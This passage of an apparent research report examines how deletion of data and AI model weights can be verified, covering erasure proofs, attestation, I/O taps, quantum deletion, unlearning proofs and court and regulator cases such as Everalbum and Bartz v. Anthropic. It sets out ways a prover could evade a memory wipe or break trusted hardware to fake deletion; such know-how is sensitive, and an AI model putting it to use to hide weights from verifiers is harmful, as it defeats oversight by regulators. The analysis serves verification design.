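In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier fills a device's entire memory with fresh random data and asks for it back. If the device returns all of it, the device had no room to keep a copy of anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as the verifier and the device holding the same value at some point in the protocol, where that value is as large as the device's writable memory.

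The data has to be random because the device could compress anything more regular. A drive full of zeros, for example, can be replaced by one short instruction. The verifier can generate the data from a 32-byte seed, so it doesn't need a second drive of the same size, but it has to keep the seed secret from the device.

Filling a 30 TB drive at 10 GB per second takes 50 minutes, and reading it back takes another 50. Requesting random blocks is faster, but the number of requests needed depends on what might be hidden on the drive.

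| Hidden on the 30 TB drive | Share of the drive | Questions for a 99.9% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB weights | 6.7% | 101 |
| 4-bit version, 560 GB | 1.9% | 367 |
| Adapter, 52 MB | 0.00017% | about 4 million |
| Encryption key, 32 bytes | almost nothing | practically the whole drive |

The verifier also has to know the drive's real capacity, including the reserve that users of a flash drive can't address. With the proportions in NIST's example, a drive sold as 30 TB would have another 4.1 TB in reserve, enough for two copies of the weights. A state that could rewrite the drive's internal software might keep the copies there and still return every random block.

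#### Keeping helpers away

The test is useless if the device can pass the random data to a second device and fetch it back when the verifier asks. For years, designers therefore assumed the device was completely cut off during the test, for instance by a Faraday cage or radio jamming.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, 2024) replace this with a weaker condition, that any helper is farther away than the device. Once the memory is full, the verifier asks a series of quick questions and times each answer. If the device has to ask a distant helper, the answer arrives too late. In one protocol, the verifier sends all the random data. In the other two, it sends only a short seed, from which the device computes the data. This computation takes long enough that a device that has deleted part of the result can't recompute it in time.

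In a data centre, the helper could be in the next rack. A signal travelling at the speed of light covers ten metres and back in 0.07 microseconds, while reading a block from a flash drive typically takes tens of microseconds. Timing therefore can't distinguish a drive that holds the data from one that gets it from a nearby helper.

*Memory Wipes*, by the design company Amodo, describes how an attacker could evade a wipe of a GB200, one of Nvidia's large AI systems. If the operator wipes one disk at a time, the attacker can keep moving the data to a disk that isn't being tested, and the verifier may not be able to observe the traffic between the system's compute trays. The operator therefore has to wipe all the memory and disks together, and the verifier has to check random locations across the whole system. Some memory can't be included because it must keep drivers and keys. This exception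 matters little for 2 TB of weights, but an attacker could use the exempt memory to keep a 32-byte key that decrypts a backup stored elsewhere.

#### The comparison of 2025

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three cheap microcontrollers, the small processors in devices such as sensors. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The times below are for the fastest hash function on each device.

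| Protocol | Who produces the random data | Secure with a distant helper? | Share erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT | Verifier | No | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| KL | Verifier | No | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s |
| DFKP | Device | No | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| KK | Device | No | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| PoSE-random | Verifier | Yes | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
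| PoSE-graph | Device | Yes | 90% | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| PoSE-light | Device | Yes | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

No protocol was best everywhere. PT and KL were fast on the two slower devices, but they have no formal security proof. On the CC2652, they took over ten times as long as DFKP, mainly because the device's Bluetooth connection added a delay to every message.

The 90% figure comes from using 71 timed questions. A device that has kept a tenth of its old contents lacks a tenth of the new data, so it would pass all 71 with a probability of about 0.9<sup>71</sup>, or less than one in a thousand. Raising the figure to 99% would take hundreds of questions.

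These protocols are meant to remove malware, which may not require erasing the last tenth of the memory. For model weights, the shares of memory they erase would be far too low. Erasing 90% of a 30 TB drive leaves 3 TB, enough for a complete copy of the 2 TB model. KK guarantees erasing only 1/32, which would leave 29 TB. Even erasing 99% leaves 300 GB, which is too little for the 4-bit version but enough for thousands of adapters.

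The times don't apply to large drives either. The work DFKP requires grows with the square of the memory size, so moving from 8 KB to 30 TB would multiply it by about 14 billion billion. Protocols in which the verifier sends the data scale much better, and a fast cable avoids the Bluetooth delays. The experiment also erased only a small area reserved for the test, because erasing more risked overwriting the program.

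*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test for the processors that serve a model. The verifier has a GPU repeatedly hash data that should be in its own memory, and measures the speed. If the data is somewhere else, the GPU takes longer because it has to fetch the data over a slower connection. A GPU whose memory is full of test data has no room for weights. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators of use, not as proofs that hold against a determined cheat.

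#### What a successful wipe leaves open

A successful wipe shows that the tested devices had no room for a copy at that moment. The company may have moved a copy elsewhere the day before, or may bring one back an hour later. These protocols also don't aim to prevent a laboratory from finding traces of old data on the storage medium.

A company that has to delete model A but may keep model B has to move B elsewhere during the wipe and bring it back afterwards. An encrypted file labelled B might actually contain A, so the verifier has to check everything that comes back, for instance against a hash of B taken before the wipe.

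### Hardware that signs statements

An attesting processor has a private key, usually from its manufacturer, and uses it to sign a statement about the software it runs. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer then knows which program produced an answer, even if the machine belongs to the prover.

In principle, this could support an upper limit on how many machines can read the weights. Suppose a program in a protected area of the processor generates a key *K* and encrypts the weights under it. The program passes *K* to at most five machines, each of which must attest that it runs the same program. On command, each machine erases *K* and signs a statement confirming it. If the program cannot export *K* or readable weights, at most five machines can ever decrypt the weights. After five signed erasures, none can, even if encrypted copies remain on tapes and in snapshots.

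Like any method that deletes data by destroying its encryption key, this works only if no readable copy exists elsewhere, so the safest course would be to train the model on attesting hardware from the first step.

Size used to be a serious obstacle. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a common version of SGX, Intel's early technology for protected memory, programs could use only about 94 MB. The 2 TB model is over 20,000 times as large. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that newer systems can protect an entire virtual machine, so operators no longer need specially written software. It also considers purely cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output, but these slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

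The greater problem is that the owner of the machines has physical access to them. A cloud customer normally uses attestation to protect data from the owner. Here the owner is the suspect, and it can work on the chips for months with laboratory equipment. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on protected areas in Intel and AMD processors, some of which worked by manipulating the voltage. They also cite a cheap, practical attack on Nvidia's confidential computing, and note that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from its security guarantees. Jain and colleagues write that someone can read the unencrypted weights in a GPU's memory by probing the hardware or bypassing its firmware.

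An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can do even more damage, because ordinary software can then sign statements that appear to come from the genuine chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a signed statement that a rival state has destroyed its keys is weak evidence by itself.

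#### Watching the machines and the wires

One response is to guard the hardware as well. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending attestation to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that outside parties can access. This would make it harder to open a processor without being noticed.

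*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world and recording a hash of everything that passes. The design does not rely on any processor that both sides must trust. The verifier can later demand the data behind any hash, and a protected facility checks that data without revealing trade secrets. A special gateway removes signals that a sender could hide in the timing or headers of messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

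The taps would also help with erasure tests, because they would make it much harder for a device behind them to get outside help unnoticed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines similar taps with memory wiping, physical monitoring and an account of what the cluster's resources were doing. None of this requires the verifier to believe the prover's answers, but the taps can't detect someone physically carrying a drive out.

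### Quantum certified deletion

When a message is sent using quantum states, the recipient can prove that it has given up the chance to read it. A sender can write a bit into a quantum particle in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the particle in the same basis gives the bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the original bit.

The sender hides a secret key in particles written in one basis, A, and mixes in check particles written in the other, B. The recipient doesn't know which are which. To delete the key, the recipient measures every particle in basis B and sends back the results. This gives the correct values for the check particles and destroys the values in the others. If the recipient had secretly read everything in basis A, each of its answers for the check particles would have a 50% chance of being right. With 100 check particles, the chance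 of getting them all right is 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>.

The proof rests on the laws of physics, so it holds however much computing power the recipient has. But it only shows that the recipient can no longer read that particular quantum message. Today's model weights are stored as ordinary data, and anyone who has them can copy them before a quantum protocol begins. The developer also knows the weights it encrypts. If a licensee receives the key in quantum form, the weights become ordinary data again once the licensee uses it to decrypt them. The technique might therefore suit a file that someone hopes never to open, such as a backup in another country, if engineers learn to store quantum states for long enough.

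### Proofs of unlearning

People who want a company to stop using their data often ask it to remove the influence of their records from a model, rather than delete the whole model. Unlearning methods do this either exactly, by retraining the model without those records, or approximately, by adjusting its weights.

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, explain why nobody can check the result from the weights alone. Training can produce the same weights with or without a particular record, so a company could leave the model as it was and claim to have retrained it. They therefore prove that the company carried out an agreed procedure. When it trains a model *M* on a dataset *D*, it publishes a short cryptographic proof that *M* came from *D*. When a user asks it to remove record *d*, it publishes another proof that

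*M*′ came from *D*′ by the agreed method, and *d* is not in *D*′.

A chain of hashes prevents the company from secretly restoring the same record later. The company could still add identical data under a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this as an open problem, because another user might honestly submit the same data. They tested the method on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, all far smaller than a frontier model.

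Weng and colleagues use an SGX processor instead. They divide the dataset into parts and train a separate small model on each, adding the data in slices and saving a checkpoint after every slice. To remove a record, the company retrains from the last checkpoint before that record's slice. An earlier study of this method found it 2.45 to 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch. The processor attests that the company retrained the right parts and that later answers to users come from the new model.

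Suppose a hospital's dataset has a million records and a patient asks the hospital to remove one. The hospital declares a new dataset of 999,999 records, retrains its model and publishes a valid proof. The proof stays valid even if last night's snapshot still contains the original dataset or a locked backup still contains the old model, because it covers only the declared dataset and the model trained on it.

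Weng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, leaving copied data, copied models and deletion from physical media out of scope. They cite the cost of storage as the reason not to worry about copies, which seems a poor reason for model weights because they are cheap to store. Their method also creates more files to delete. If the training data is split into 20 parts with 50 slices each, training saves 1,000 checkpoints. Removing one record makes about 25 of them obsolete on average, and each of those may also be in snapshots and on tape.

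Retraining can't remove old weights that a company has already released to others. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) treats a retrained model as a new release that needs its own privacy assessment, and warns that approximate unlearning is hard to verify because it takes testing to establish whether a person's data still influences the model. It suggests that training with differential privacy may suit weights that a company can't withdraw. This method adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result by more than a set amount. The guarantee holds whatever recipients do with their copies, but the model becomes less precise.

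## How courts and regulators have checked deletion

Courts and regulators that order a deletion have hardly used any of these techniques. They usually ask someone at the company to confirm in writing that the data is gone, and investigate further only if something goes wrong.

### The Cambridge Analytica certificates

In 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015 and demanded that everyone involved delete the data. According to Facebook's later written answers to US senators, Cambridge Analytica replied in January 2016 that the data was gone and that its server held no backups. Kogan signed a certificate of deletion in June 2016, and the consultancy's parent company signed one in April 2017.

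Facebook accepted these assurances without inspecting anyone's computers. Christopher Wylie, a former employee who had received the same demand, said he only had to fill in a form and send it back. In March 2018 he took his story to the press, and the New York Times reported that it had seen some of the raw data. Facebook then sent forensic examiners to Cambridge Analytica's London office. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked them to leave because it was preparing its own search, which it carried out under a warrant a few days later. By then, more than two years had passed since the first assurance, and anyone with the data could have copied it many times.

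Cambridge Analytica could have truthfully certified that it had deleted the raw data and still kept any models it had built from that data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, addressed this in its 2019 final order. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the company had to destroy the data and everything that originated from it, including "any algorithms or equations". But Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt the year before, so hardly anyone was left to carry out the order.

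### Models that the FTC has ordered companies to destroy

The FTC's best-known order of this kind concerns Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of switching on face recognition for most users without asking, and of breaking its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the accusations.

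The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and to delete every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data. That wording seems broad enough to cover fine-tuned and quantised versions. For each of the three deletions, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury.

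Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the order as a change in the FTC's approach. JOLT Digest reports that he contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both companies kept the algorithms they had developed with unlawfully obtained data.

The deletion clause doesn't mention backups, although "all photos and videos" must include the ones on tape. If Everalbum kept its backups for 15 weeks, the last backup made before the order would still have existed after both deadlines, and an officer could have signed truthfully only if the company had destroyed its backups early or removed the photos and models from them. The clause exempts files that the law requires the company to keep, but not backups that are inconvenient to change. It also doesn't require the officer to say which systems the company searched.

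The FTC has ways to check the statement afterwards. It can demand further sworn reports and records within ten days, interview employees who agree to it, and send investigators who pose as customers or suppliers. The company must keep all the records it needs to demonstrate compliance, and the order normally lasts 20 years. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that Everalbum also had to submit a compliance report after one year, which the FTC promised to make public. But the order did not require an outside examiner to inspect the company's storage. The FTC was relying mainly on the word of a company it had just accused of breaking its promises about deletion, although this time the company could be prosecuted for breaking its promise.

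Similar orders followed. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. It also had to delete that data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2023 the FTC required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models based on customers' videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

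Copies that a company has shared with others are a harder problem. They came up later in 2023 in the case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Inside Privacy explains that the FTC's order covers the images and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to identify every third party that had received them and tell it to delete them too. The FTC had alleged that Rite Aid carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and had no records of them. A company with such gaps may struggle to list everyone who has a copy, and telling a supplier to delete its copy is not evidence that it did.

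Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when it settled, and the settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2023). The company went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its last stores that October. If a forgotten backup turns up after a company has closed, the regulator may have nobody to hold responsible.

### The pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

In the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). According to the court's *Order on Class Certification*, the company took at least two million books from PiLiMi alone in July 2022, as e-book, PDF and text files. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion, and their *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also obliges Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files and "any copies that originate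 from the torrented copies".

| | Everalbum order | Bartz settlement |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must destroy | Photos, face data and models | Pirated files and copies made from them |
| Trained models | Included | Not mentioned |
| Backups | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | 30 or 90 days after the order | 30 days after final judgment |
| Evidence | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury | Written certification |
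| Who receives it | The FTC | The authors' lawyers |
| If the law requires the company to keep some files | It must describe them, give the reason, and swear to their deletion once the duty ends | It may keep them, and the clause requires no list |

Whether the settlement covers a copy depends on the copy's origin, which makes compliance hard to check. Anthropic also bought printed books and scanned them, and it may keep the scans and anything made from them. If it has two plain-text versions of the same novel, one extracted from a pirated e-book and one from a scan, it must destroy the first but may keep the second. Hashes of the downloaded files would identify unchanged originals but not text extracted from them. An inspector could look for typical scanning errors, such as misread letters or a page number in the middle of a sentence, but text-cleaning programs remove many of these. If a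 deduplication program then deleted one version, only the company's own processing records would show which one remained.

#### Models and checkpoints

The destruction clause covers files of books and doesn't mention models. Elsewhere in the agreement, Anthropic states that no part of either collection was in the training data of any of its commercially released language models. One class member nevertheless asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to order the deletion of AI models. The court rejected the request in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) because it went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

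Anthropic's statement doesn't cover models that the company never released. In an August 2026 filing in another lawsuit, the company said it had halted a training run in 2022 to remove the LibGen and PiLiMi books (PayAuthors, *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run*, 2026). If the run had already processed some of those books and Anthropic still has a checkpoint from before the interruption, the statement doesn't cover that checkpoint. Whether the destruction clause covers it depends on when a model counts as a copy of its training data, which is unsettled.

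#### Whether the files are gone

The court approved the settlement and entered judgment on 20 July 2026, so the 30 days ended on 19 August. The agreement defines final judgment as the judgment entered on approval, which suggests that Anthropic could not wait for appeals. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports three appeals. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the legal fees, as Berg also reports in *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* (2026). The third came from a class member who objected to the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments. Powers, a class member, wrote in mid-November in *Anthropic Settlement* (2026) that payments were due to start on 23 November.

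The exception for evidence may delay the destruction much longer than the appeals do. The clause does not require Anthropic to destroy files it has a legal duty to preserve, and some authors left the settlement to sue on their own. On the day of the deadline, Anthropic answered one of them, Daniel Gilbert, and admitted that the versions it had downloaded contained at least some portion of his book, PayAuthors reports. Other authors who opted out have agreed with Anthropic to mediate by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026). The downloaded files are obvious evidence in these cases, so Anthropic probably has to keep at least some of them until the cases end.

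It is less clear how many books Anthropic has to keep. The court counted 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, or 0.4% of the 482,460 works on the settlement's list. Anthropic could in theory keep only those books, but deleting the rest could destroy evidence that authors may need to show how the company stored and used the collection.

The Authors Guild lists the destruction among the settlement's benefits to authors, with the same reservation about evidence. The certification goes only to the authors' lawyers, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish it or file it with the court, so an individual author might not know whether the files still exist. If evidence of a false certification emerged, either side could return to the court, which has kept the power to enforce the settlement.

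### When a court stops deletion

A court has also stopped a company from deleting data. On 13 May 2025, in copyright cases that the New York Times and others had brought in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their conversations, so the evidence might be disappearing.

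OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have seen it disappear, even though OpenAI kept a copy in separate storage. The order applied to most consumer accounts but not, for example, to ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's duty to save new logs mostly ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, but the logs already saved remained available as evidence.

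OpenAI couldn't obey the court order to keep chats and also delete them when users asked. A company in that position can at least disclose what it is keeping and why, as the Everalbum order requires. Without that disclosure, an outsider who later finds a supposedly deleted file can't easily tell whether the company lied about deleting it or kept it because a court required it to.

In the same litigation, authors want to know about two book collections, books1 and books2, that OpenAI says it no longer has. OpenAI used them to train earlier models and deleted them in 2022, before the authors sued. The authors suspect that the books came from LibGen. OpenAI first said it had deleted the collections because it was no longer using them, then argued that its reasons were confidential between the company and its lawyers. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages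 about the deletion.

Messages of this kind can be better evidence than a certificate because the people who wrote them weren't trying to convince a judge. An engineer might have asked a colleague to clear a backup, or mentioned another folder that still had the files. But the messages mainly show what people at the company intended and believed, and an engineer who had forgotten a copy wouldn't have mentioned it.

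### Backups under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain cases, to have their personal data erased without undue delay. It makes no special exception for backups. Regulators have had to decide what a company should do if it can delete a customer's record from its database but can't remove it from a backup without destroying the whole backup.

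The ICO, which enforces nearly identical rules in the UK, accepts that the record may stay in the backup for a while if the company puts it "beyond use". This means that the company

- doesn't use the record to make decisions about the person or affect them in any other way
- gives no other organisation access to it
- protects it with appropriate security
- commits itself to deleting it permanently when that becomes possible.

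The company must also tell the person clearly what will happen to the backup. For example, a hospital that keeps backups for 90 days could delete a patient's record from its live system immediately and explain that the last backup containing it will expire in 90 days.

Putting data beyond use is a promise about how a company will treat the physical copies, and doesn't reduce their number. An inspector can check parts of this promise, such as who has permission to restore the backup and when it expires, and can ask the company to restore an old backup to see whether the company removes the deleted records again. Putting data beyond use is a sensible compromise for most personal records, where the main danger is that an honest company keeps using them. It would be a poor response to an order to destroy a dangerous model, because the company's promise doesn't bind a thief who takes the backup.

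The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, chose the right to erasure as the subject of its coordinated action for 2025. Thirty-two authorities took part, some through questionnaires and some through formal investigations. Their report in early 2026 listed deletion from backups among the recurring problems, along with unclear retention periods and weak anonymisation that companies used instead of deletion. Questionnaires are a good way to find companies with no procedure for backups, since many will admit it, but they can't show whether the procedures other companies describe work.

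The French regulator, the CNIL, put the burden of proving deletion on Clearview AI, which had built a face recognition database from photos on the internet. In October 2022 it fined Clearview €20 million and gave it two months to delete the data of people in France. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so in 2023 the CNIL demanded another €5.2 million without having to find a surviving photo first. This rule works well against a company that ignores an order, but if a company certifies that it deleted the data, the regulator still has to find out whether that is true.

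### Deletion under supervision

A few authorities have required someone to be present during deletion. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court gave the companies behind Worldcoin, a project that had offered people cryptocurrency for iris scans, seven days to delete the biometric data they had collected in Kenya. The country's Data Protection Commissioner was to supervise the deletion.

The seven-day deadline is shorter than most backup schedules, so a company with ordinary backups would have had to destroy some of them early. A supervisor in Nairobi also can't learn much by watching an engineer delete a database on a server abroad, because the confirmation on the screen comes from the company's own software. Worldcoin's developer announced in 2024 that it was splitting its stored iris codes into encrypted shares and giving them to different organisations. To supervise the deletion of codes stored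 that way, the commissioner would have to watch enough of these organisations destroy their shares, and would still have to take the company's word that nobody had reassembled a code beforehand.

Watching someone destroy a disk is much more convincing. In July 2013, staff of the Guardian in London used drills and angle grinders to destroy computers that held secret documents from Edward Snowden, while two technicians from the British intelligence agency GCHQ watched. This was almost perfect evidence that the files on those computers were gone. But the newspaper's editor had already told the government that there were other copies in the United States and Brazil, and the Guardian kept reporting on the documents from New York.

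### What a sworn certificate is worth

These cases used evidence of very different strength.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsworn certificate | Cambridge Analytica | That someone accepted responsibility for the claim | Lies and forgotten copies |
| Sworn statement | Everalbum | The same, with a risk of prosecution | Forgotten copies, and lies that nobody exposes |
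| Internal documents | OpenAI's messages about its book collections | What staff did and believed at the time | Copies that nobody wrote about |
| Outside examiner | The ICO's search of Cambridge Analytica | What is on the machines examined | Machines elsewhere, and anything removed earlier |
| Supervised destruction | The Guardian's computers | That particular devices are unreadable | Every other device |

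The stronger forms of evidence cover fewer places. An examiner can confirm that a disk contains no copy of a model, but only with access to that disk. An officer who certifies under oath that the company has deleted all copies makes a claim about every disk, tape and cloud account it has. No inspection can cover as much, which is the best argument for certificates.

A finance director who may go to prison for signing a false certificate will probably ask the engineers for a list of backups first, and that list will be available to investigators later. A single surviving copy would prove the certificate false, even years afterwards, and any employee who knows about one can report it.

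The threat depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of exposure. Violating an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately, so a year-long violation can bring a fine of at least $18 million. Using the earlier figure of a 14% chance that someone reports a hidden copy known to three people, the expected fine over five years is about $13 million, far less than the hundreds of millions that a frontier model may cost to train. With a penalty as large as Facebook's $5 billion, the expected cost would be about $700 million. Few companies could expect a fine of that size, but the person who signs also risks a perjury charge, which can bring up to five years in prison under US federal law.

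To prove perjury, prosecutors would have to show that the person who signed didn't believe the statement. An officer who asked the right people and was told that every copy had been deleted hasn't committed perjury, even if the weights are still on an old test server. The signature is evidence of what the officer believed. Fear of prison helps find forgotten copies only if it leads to a better search.

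Penalties also come too late when the harm is irreversible. If a company secretly keeps a million photos, a court can still make it compensate the people in them. But if someone steals a dangerous model from a backup that should have been deleted, fining the company doesn't get the weights back. Rival states may not obey any court, and a government that approved a false declaration won't prosecute the official who signed it.

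Some of these weaknesses would be easy to reduce. A regulator could require the certificate to list the systems searched, the hashes used, the erasure method, the expiry date of the last backup, and anyone outside the company who received a copy. An examiner could then check a random sample of those entries and interview the engineers who did the work. A false or careless certificate would be easier to expose, because the officer would have sworn to many separate facts that someone could compare with purchase records, cloud bills and logs.
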